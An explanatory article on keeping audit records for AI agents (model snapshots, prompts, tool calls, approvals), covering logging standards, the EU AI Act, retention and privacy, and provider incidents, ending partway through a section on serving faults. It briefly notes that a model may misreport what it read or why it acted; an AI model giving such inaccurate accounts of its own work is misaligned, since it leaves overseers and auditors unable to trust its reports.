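# Recording model versions, evaluations and tool calls so that AI systems can be audited

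## What must be recorded before an AI system can be audited?

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against existing written criteria such as a law, a contract or a company's own rules. Auditors rarely see the system at work and usually arrive months afterwards, so what they can establish depends on the records other people chose to keep. This is a modest problem for a payroll program, because the same version gives the same result from the same figures. It is a much bigger problem for systems built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in words. The same request can get different answers on different days, the model's developer releases new versions every few months, and the company using the model rewrites its instructions in between. Many of these systems now also work as agents that look things up, change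 records, send letters and spend money over long chains of steps, mostly with nobody watching.

The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Each usually holds part of the evidence about a single decision.

### Audits, logs, traces and trails

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on logging in AI systems, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. A company can audit itself (a first-party audit), or be audited by a customer or other interested party (second-party) or by an independent body such as a certifier or a government agency (third-party). Because internal audits count, an auditor can be "independent" without coming from outside the company.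 The draft defines auditability as the capability of collecting and making available the evidence that an audit needs, and a log as a store of information about events in the system. A log is made up of entries, each of which can hold a time, a source, a type of event and the content itself.

These definitions are close to final. Smith reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), that the standard had reached its last draft stage, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in November on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

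The draft defines neither "trace" nor "audit trail". A trace is the linked record of one agent run, with its model calls, tool calls, results, errors and human interventions. An audit trail covers far more time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and governance decisions across a model's life. Tamper-evident means that a reader can detect later alterations, typically because each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before. A trace might cover ten minutes and an audit trail three years, and an auditor generally needs both. (Traceability has yet another sense. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, use it for linking a model's output back to its training data, which is a separate problem that run records do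 not solve.)

### How an agent works

An agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary software called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and treats it as common to all AI agents.

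The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: a system prompt with standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, anything from memory, and the user's request. The model then returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the operation, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. *Codex, Behind the Harness* (Kundel, 2026) explains that the harness also carries state from one interaction to the next.

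Each pass makes the context longer. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. Harnesses therefore shorten older material, often by having a model summarise it. The stored transcript can then include details that were missing from the summary the model had when it made a decision. On one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, methods for shortening the context kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. To know what the model saw, an auditor needs a record of the exact context of each call.

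### What can change the outcome

Models come in snapshots, fixed releases that usually carry a date or version number. Software often requests a model through an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot without changing the name, so the record must identify the snapshot itself. It must also include the sampling settings, which control, among other things, how random the choice of each word is. The system prompt, the tool definitions, the agent's memory, the documents it retrieves and the version of the harness must be recorded too, as must the state of the outside world when the agent looked at it, such as the contents of a customer database that staff have since edited.

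An audit record should cover the harness, the software that runs the model, as well as the model itself, because both affect the results. In studies that Shah and Kathrotia collected, coding harnesses running the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in the tokens (word fragments) they used per solved task, and the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a public example. In spring 2026 its users complained for about two months that its work had got worse. They were right, but the cause was three changes to the harness rather than the models themselves, as Willison (2026) noted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One changed the default reasoning effort. Another, made on March 26, had a bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third, added on April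 16, was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Later tests showed that this line reduced quality by 3 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

Anthropic wrote that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its internal use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. A log that recorded only the model's name would have shown "Opus 4.6" before, during and after that four-day prompt change.

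### A rejected claim

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle household claims. On 9 March 2026 it rejects a claim for €6,200 of water damage. Eight months later an auditor asks which model ran, what it saw, which tools it called, who had approved the release, and on what test results. (The insurer is invented. Ojewale and colleagues tell a similar story about a bank's mortgage assistant, and remark that in many real deployments the answers lie scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.)

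Part of what the auditor needs is a configuration record, the list of exact versions of everything that shaped the run.

| Part | Entry for this run | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 15 January 2026, requested through the alias "latest" | The alias alone could mean any of several releases |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort | Any idea of how much chance, or a lowered setting, affected the answer |
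| System prompt | Version 41, with full text | The instructions on when to reject |
| Tool definitions | Four tools, described as the model read them | Whether the model skipped a check or never had the tool for it |
| Memory | Two notes from the customer's earlier claim | Whether an old note tipped the decision |
| Document index | Build of 1 March 2026 | Which documents a search could have found |
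| Harness | Version 3.8, with its rule for shortening long files | Whether part of the claim file dropped out before the model read it |
| Outside state | Copies of all tool results, in the trace | The customer's policy data as of March; the database now holds November's |

The rest is a list of events. Some happened weeks before the claim arrived.

| When | Event | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
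| 2 February | Evaluation | Snapshot of 15 January with prompt version 40; 600 past claims; 94% agreement with human adjusters |
| 5 February | Approval | Head of claims; household claims up to €20,000; link to the evaluation |
| 9 February | Deployment | Configuration that went live, and for which customers |
| 24 February | Prompt change and waiver | Version 40 replaced by 41; claims manager waives a new test until 31 March because "only the wording changed" |
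| 9 March, 10:14:02 | Run starts | Claim number; link to the configuration record |
| 10:14:05 | Tool call: fetch policy | Policy number; result: customer insured under the 2025 terms |
| 10:14:11 | Tool call: search documents | Search words; result: clause 7.3 of the 2024 terms |
| 10:14:19 | Tool call: propose rejection | Amount; reason, citing clause 7.3 |
| 10:31:47 | Human approval | Adjuster's name; what the screen displayed |
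| 10:31:48 | Rejection letter sent | Text of the letter |

With both tables, the auditor can answer all five questions, and two of the answers reveal problems. The agent applied a clause from the wrong year's terms, and the test results behind the release are for prompt version 40, although the claim was handled by version 41, which nobody had tested. If the text of the search result were missing, she could see only that the agent had consulted the policy terms, and it would appear to have checked them properly. The 94% would appear to apply to version 41 if the entry for 24 February were missing.

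Published lists of what an agent's records should contain are similar to this one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that an agent's actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". It makes developers responsible for capturing inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and deployers responsible for configuring the logging for their own setting. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one recoverable chain from the user's request to human approval and final action. Both also include the model's reasoning, which is worth keeping but is weaker evidence. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write the records.

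### When a field is missing

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reduce an audit of an agent to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They distinguish between an action that appears in the log and one that an auditor can reconstruct. If the log shows a database call but neither the query nor the returned data, an auditor can tell that the call happened but can't reconstruct it.

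The paper also gives a formal result about any rule π that a machine could check, such as "a human must approve any rejection above €5,000 before the letter goes out". Checking this rule requires a set of fields, F<sub>π</sub>, consisting of the decision, the amount, the approval and the times. If any field in F<sub>π</sub> is absent from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the verdict is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "complied" or "violated". The paper acknowledges that this result is not deep, but it means that an insurer could log ten million events and still be unable to show that it had ever obeyed its own approval rule, because its logs had no field for approvals. A later investigation could not add that field, since the system never captured the information.

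A missing log entry is also ambiguous. If the trace for 9 March had no approval entry, the adjuster might have skipped the approval, or the harness might have failed to log it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and treat the problem as open.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which Kekatos and colleagues ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules about the order of events the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action. Those logs came from research benchmarks, and companies may well keep better ones. But anyone who logs only what the test software happens to save should expect the same gaps.

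### Recording the decisions around the model

The February entries in the claims case follow the framework of Ojewale and colleagues, who set out what to record at each stage of a model's life. For pretraining, when a developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, they want records of the source and licence of each part of the data, the filtering steps, the training configuration and the test results that justified release. A company that selects a base model should record its exact version, how the company obtained access, and the intended and excluded uses. If the company trains the model further, it should record the datasets and versions it used. If it only configures the model, it should version its prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, and record who made each change and when. Deployment entries cover what went live, the settings, who it was for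 and who could roll it back. Monitoring entries cover periodic checks, incidents and what people did about them.

Human decisions go into the same record as approvals, risk waivers or attestations. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a person's formal statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the conditions and the exact versions it applies to.

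Approvals should be recorded with technical changes rather than left in the email system, because an auditor usually needs to check how the two fit together, such as whether an approval came before the deployment and covered the version that went live. If both kinds of entry share identifiers and a clock, she can check this by filtering and sorting. An organisation can also require every deployment entry to have an earlier approval for the same scope. The insurer's provider, which holds the training records, need not hand them over. It can publish a signed reference and a few non-sensitive fields, which are enough for an auditor to verify the link.

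This differs from a model card, the short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Model cards are useful, but people compile them by hand, and each describes a system at one moment, usually its release. A card for the insurer's agent from early February could be accurate and still omit the prompt change of the 24th.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source Python library. One component attaches to a common training program and logs each run's settings and results. Another sits in front of a deployed model and logs fingerprints of requests and responses, which limits how much private text is stored. Risk and compliance staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool. All these records go into one append-only file, and a checking function reports the first entry that does not match.

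Nian and colleagues point out that the framework records the lifecycle of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has event types for the start of training and the completion of a deployment, but none for tool calls, retries or handing tasks to other agents. The insurer would also need a trace of the agent's run to explain what happened on 9 March.

Ojewale and colleagues offer a design and a working prototype, but they did not test whether audit trails improve audits. They leave to future work any study of whether auditors find more, or find it faster, when they have a trail. They also say that a trail establishes the order of events but not their cause. An auditor could use the insurer's trail to prove that the prompt changed thirteen days before the rejection, but not that the insurer would have paid the claim under the old prompt.

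## What do management standards and laws require to be kept?

The insurer in the claims case chose to keep good records. Whether anyone could have required it to do so depends on management standards, logging standards and laws. A management standard covers how an organisation runs itself. A logging standard covers what a system's records should contain, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or law refers to it. A law binds the parties it names but usually leaves the technical detail to standards. In the European Union, the law came first, and the European logging standards meant to support it were still drafts in December 2026.

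### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews that an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The standard dates from 2023, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) is the European edition, dated 18 March. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so both the insurer and the company that trained its model could hold a certificate. Each certificate would cover the holder's management system, but not the claims agent as a product or any particular run.

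Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any out. Control A.6.2.6 requires it to define what a system needs in operation, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates. A.6.2.7 requires it to determine what technical documentation each group of readers needs, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities. A.6.2.8 requires it to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The accompanying guidance suggests logging details such as the date and time of each use and any outputs outside the intended range. None of the three controls prescribes a field for the model snapshot, the prompt or a tool call.

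ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, mainly on what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Under the general rules, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Auditors read the policies, interview the people responsible, and check a sample of records to see whether the organisation follows its policies.

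Suppose the insurer had held such a certificate on 9 March. If its logging policy required only the model's name, a log full of "latest" entries would have complied, and a certifier could have accepted it. The certificate would still be useful to a later auditor, because it makes it more likely that somebody was looking after the logs and that a trace for that day exists. But it doesn't show whether the trace includes the text of clause 7.3. The auditor should also check the certificate's scope, since a company can certify one department and leave out the one that handles claims.

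EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for providers under the EU's AI Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities therefore assume that a provider following it meets Article 17, on quality management, unless they find otherwise. A harmonised standard gets this presumption of conformity from its citation in the Official Journal, so the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't confer it merely by being a European standard.

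EN 18286 has a narrower aim than ISO/IEC 42001 and is probably more useful to a regulator. The October 2025 draft defined quality as meeting regulatory requirements, leaving out the customer expectations that ordinary quality management includes. It had separate clauses for testing, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The clause on changes would have covered the insurer's prompt change of 24 February. But for logging, the draft referred the provider to a harmonised standard, specifications adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or a technical solution of its own.

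### The draft logging standards

The international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, which ties it to the AI Act, are meant to fill that gap. Smith describes this as a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, with the technical specification written internationally.

Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. The international draft uses "should" or "can" for much of what an auditor of an AI agent would want.

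Clause 5 of the ISO/IEC draft sets the general requirements. Logging functions must make it possible to connect related events and entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The provider's technical documentation must explain and justify how it decided which events to log, how precise its timestamps are, and what limits it accepted because of privacy or storage. It must also cover failures, such as what the system does when the log's memory is full. If tool results are missing from a log, an auditor should therefore find a written reason and can judge whether it was a good one.

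Clause 6, on design, makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to detect and log. A log *can* draw on sources such as messages between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. Tool calls fit both descriptions quite well, but a provider could leave them out without violating that provision. Entries *should* have timestamps and, where technically feasible, *should* follow the order of events.

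Clause 7 sets out what triggers an entry. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Human oversight can also trigger an entry, as can automated monitoring, for instance when it detects unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual loss of fit between the model and the data it receives). No heading in the clause mentions a tool call, a prompt or a change of model.

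The required information is in clause 8. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German association for electrical engineering, summarises it as error codes and messages, severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This list is sensible for recording breakdowns, but the insurer's agent did not break down. Its search returned a clause, the model cited it, and the letter went out. A log designed around faults would have recorded the claim as a request and its rejection as an outcome, but might have recorded very little about the steps between them.

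Clause 9 covers storage and access. As VDE summarises it, organisations need long-term storage only for logs that a law or regulation requires, and those logs need secure backups. Written rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. A third party, which would include an outside auditor, gets access only if it has permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion once it no longer needs the data.

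The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is surely true, but a provider that logs little at first and adds more after the first complaint will have no good record of the run that led to it.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, goes somewhat further. It defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its automatic logs. The reconstruction must give enough detail for an authority or provider to check whether the system operated within its intended purpose and whether it conformed to the version that the provider had placed on the market. Checking conformity requires knowing which version ran, so the definition comes close to requiring a version identifier in the log. What counts as the version is less clear. A provider could call the whole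 claims agent "version 3.8" even if that number didn't cover the alias or the prompt.

CEN's draft also defines "event" to include an expected change that does not happen. Under that definition, a log could record that an approval never came, so an auditor would not have to guess what a missing approval meant.

The provider then chooses a level of traceability to suit the hazards it has identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This makes more sense than keeping them for a fixed number of months, although the provider has to predict how long the harm will take to surface.

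CEN put its draft out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication scheduled for 30 May 2027. DIN's project page still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. Neither text gives providers a presumption of conformity yet.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *Article 12* requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A system can be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

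Article 12 gives the logs three purposes, which VDE lists with the related provisions. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification (a later change that affects its compliance or its purpose), support the provider's monitoring after release, and support the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act mostly describes what the logs are for, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that it gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

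Article 12 prescribes minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, wrongly gives much the same four fields as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

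The other record-keeping duties are spread over several articles.

| Provision | Who | What they must keep or do | For how long, or by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation, written before release and kept up to date | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
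| Article 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control; monitoring in line with the provider's instructions | At least six months for the logs |
| Article 72 | Provider | A monitoring plan, and data on how the system performs in use | Over the system's lifetime |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report of a serious incident to the national authority | At most 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive cases |

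Annex IV is the most specific of these provisions and lists what the technical documentation must contain. The documentation must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and how the provider used or modified third-party systems and tools. It must also include test logs and test reports, both dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe relevant changes over the system's life. A provider that fully met these requirements would have produced most of the February entries in the claims case.

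Under Article 73, a provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Correcting an agent's prompt could be such a change.

The documentation of how a system was built and meant to work must be kept for ten years, but the logs of what it did only need to be kept for six months. A year after a decision, an authority could therefore have full documentation of the system but no logs of what it did, even if everyone had obeyed the law.

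None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for most regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The reasons given in its recitals include the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. If CEN keeps to its schedule, the logging standard will be published about six months before providers of Annex III systems have to comply.

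The regulation also changed some of the duties themselves. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may supply the information required by Annex IV on a simplified form, which the Commission is still to design under the regulation. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles include the documentation and logging duties, so the rules for an AI component in a machine may end up different from those for hiring software.

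Article 25(4), also amended, is important for agents because companies often build them from other companies' parts. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give so that the provider can comply. A provider could use this to insist on exact snapshot names and notice of changes, though the provision lists neither. Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

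### Documentation for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into many different products, have separate duties under Article 53. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. They must document each model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give companies that build on the model a different set of documents covering, among other things, the model's capabilities and limits, its release date, how it interacts with other software and, where applicable, the versions of relevant software.

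Under the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, developers that sign up also keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after release. The old versions could help an auditor find out what the developer knew about the snapshot of 15 January. She couldn't use them to confirm that the insurer's request on 9 March reached that snapshot, because these duties don't require a log of individual requests.

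### The rejected claim under these rules

The high-risk list in Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it excludes household claims. An agent that rejects a €6,200 claim for water damage is therefore not high-risk on that ground, and would not be in 2028 either. EIOPA, Europe's insurance supervisor, addresses such systems in an August 2025 opinion, where it expects insurers to keep records that allow traceability in proportion to the risk. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new list of fields to record.

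If an insurer built the same agent for its own use and priced health insurance with it in 2028, the insurer would be both provider and deployer under the Act.

| Record | Under the AI Act | Under the draft standards |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Versions of the system and relevant software, in the documentation; no mention of snapshots or aliases | CEN: enough to check conformity with the version placed on the market |
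| Prompt, tool definitions and memory | Not named; partly covered as design choices or later changes | Left to the provider's assessment of risk |
| Test results | Signed and dated logs and reports | EN 18286 has a clause on verification and validation |
| Prompt change and waiver | Description of relevant changes; no mention of waivers | EN 18286 has a clause on changes |
| Tool calls and their results | Not named; in the log if relevant to Article 12's purposes | ISO/IEC: can be logged as exchanges with components or use of external data |
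| Human approval | Named reviewers required only for remote biometric identification | ISO/IEC: human oversight is a trigger for logging |

The firmest duties concern testing and documentation, for which the law lists the required records. What must be recorded while the system runs depends almost entirely on what the provider judged relevant to risk. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls or the version of a remote service. Annex IV does mention programming interfaces (APIs), but as a form in which a provider may offer its system, like a download. It doesn't separately require a record of which version of an outside API the system called on a given day.

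An insurer could reasonably argue that the search result of 10:14:11 is relevant, since such an agent can clearly do harm by retrieving the wrong terms. It could also argue that logging every retrieved document would store too much personal data. Until the standards are final and authorities have decided some cases, an auditor will have trouble calling either position a breach.

Even a perfect log could be deleted before the auditor needs it. A trace made on 9 March reaches its six-month minimum on 9 September, so a company that keeps it only that long will delete it two months before the auditor in the claims case arrives in November. Article 19 requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one, and a provider whose customers can dispute a decision for years should probably set its retention period to match.

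### Guidance in the United States and Australia

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to AI, with separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue is more specific about log entries than the AI Act. An audit record must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and which people or other entities were associated with it. Tool calls and approvals both fit easily into those fields. The organisation still chooses which events to log and how long to keep the records.

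In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST sought comments on how organisations can verifiably record an AI agent's actions and link them to the person who authorised them. If an agent acts through an employee's account, an ordinary security log will record its actions under the employee's name. The request for comments is evidence that NIST considered these questions unsettled. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is separate.

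Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government's use of AI in July 2025. The standard calls for end-to-end auditability, checks on data and models across a system's life, and version control throughout development. An agency that followed it would be well placed to say which model and data it used. The standard is for government agencies, so it would not cover an Australian insurer. It describes practices, which makes it closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a specification of what a trace must contain.

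### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A good trace of the claims agent contains a customer's name, address and policy, and perhaps photographs of her home. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act does not override this, because Article 2(7), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, applies data protection law to personal data processed in connection with the Act's duties. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

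A legal duty to keep a record is itself a ground for keeping it, and the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, which limits the conflict between the two laws. Keeping more than the law strictly requires is harder to justify. Where the law names no fields, an insurer that stores complete contexts for five years has to justify doing so, and the chance that an auditor might want them one day is a weak justification. The insurer has a much better case if it works out which disputes can arise, how long customers have to bring them and which fields would settle them.

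In one case, the AI Act requires providers to delete evidence. The new Article 4a lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Their records must explain why they needed the data. A later auditor can read that explanation and any test results that were kept, but can't rerun the test on the same people's data.

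Companies can reduce the conflict by storing the contents of a run separately from the log of events, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. Fingerprints, as used in the library by Ojewale and colleagues, reduce it further. If the customer still has the rejection letter, its fingerprint can confirm that the agent sent this text, but a fingerprint can't recover a text that nobody has kept. Keeping only the fingerprint of the 9 March search result would therefore protect the customer's privacy but remove the only proof that the agent had read the wrong year's terms.

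Contracts with model developers add a further limit. In 2025 OpenAI's standard practice was to keep API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, mainly to detect abuse. Some customers had zero-retention agreements, under which OpenAI did not store this data in those logs. Banks, hospitals and insurers have good reasons to want such an agreement. But the law's duties on logs cover only logs under a party's control, so a developer that stores no logs has none to hand over. The deployer then has the only copy, and under either arrangement it would have the only copy after eight months.

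A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and the news organisations in the case argued that chats deleted by users might contain evidence of copying. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order applied to most ChatGPT users and ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to API customers with zero-retention agreements.

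OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already set aside stayed available for the case. For more than four months before that, OpenAI had kept chats that customers asked it to delete, but it had no stored logs to preserve for customers with zero retention.

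## How can an auditor tell which model produced an answer?

The configuration record in the claims case lists a snapshot of 15 January 2026. The insurer never saw that snapshot, because the model ran on the provider's computers. It received only text and a model name that the provider's software attached. An auditor who wants more evidence than this name can find out how the provider uses its model names, read its incident reports, and test whether the answers resemble those of the named model. If the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) are public, she may also be able to check the files.

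### Requested names and reported names

In OpenAI's list of model names, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a dated snapshot. An alias can also stand for one member of a family. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for plain "gpt-5.6" go to Sol.

A model name without a date may be an alias, or it may refer to one fixed version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's ID as "claude-fable-5-1", and the next release has the ID "claude-fable-5-2". The number distinguishes the two releases, but an auditor can't tell from the ID alone whether Anthropic may change what runs under it. To find out, the auditor needs the provider's written version policy as it stood on the day of the call.

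Snapshots of one model can behave quite differently. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* warns that the same messages could work differently after a switch from the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to the August one. It advises developers to run their own tests and to pin the version, which means requesting a snapshot by its full name. Pinning helps only until the provider retires the snapshot.

APIs usually return a model name with each answer. If the request used an alias, the returned name is often that of the snapshot. A log should keep both the requested and returned names. In the claims case, the request contained only the word "latest", so the January date must have come from the provider. The returned name is better evidence than the requested one, but a serving fault or a dishonest reseller can attach the expected name to another model's answer.

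Some APIs also return a backend fingerprint. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* explains that this string represents the backend configuration the model runs with. Developers use it with a seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable, although Microsoft promises only its best effort. If the fingerprint differs between two calls, the backend changed, which may be why the answers differ, but the string doesn't show what changed. It also isn't a cryptographic fingerprint that a customer could compute from the weights and compare.

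The ID of each request is also worth logging. OpenAI recommends this, and its support staff can use the ID in troubleshooting. The ID may be an auditor's only way to match an entry in the insurer's log to one in the provider's, and this works only while the provider keeps its log.

### What can change under the same name

Routing is the choice of a model or server for each request. A service might send easy questions to a small model or move traffic to the least busy servers, but the customer sees the same name in either case.

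Fallback models are a more visible case. Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers can lead it to refuse a request, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to plan for retrying on another Claude model. For Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks that qualify for a billing credit. A company could therefore configure its agent to use Fable 5.1 and still send a customer a letter that Opus 4.8 wrote. To catch this, the harness has to log every attempt, including the refusal, with the model name returned each time.

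Providers can also quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The quantised model usually gives similar but not identical answers.

The record should also include the speed option used. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode on several cloud platforms at twice the price. A log with only the model ID might not show which mode or platform handled a call. The platform mattered a great deal in the following case.

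### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. The faults were in the systems that run the models, unlike the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which were in the harness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the 2025 faults in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
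|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September, after 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 2 September, after 8 days |
| Compiler fault in choosing words | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

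The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing made this far more common. Routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to a wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

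The second was a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 hid the third fault until August. To produce each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and draws from the top of the list. On the TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. These steps could rank different tokens first, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. The workaround dealt with this problem. In August, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the top candidates. The method sometimes returned completely wrong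 results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

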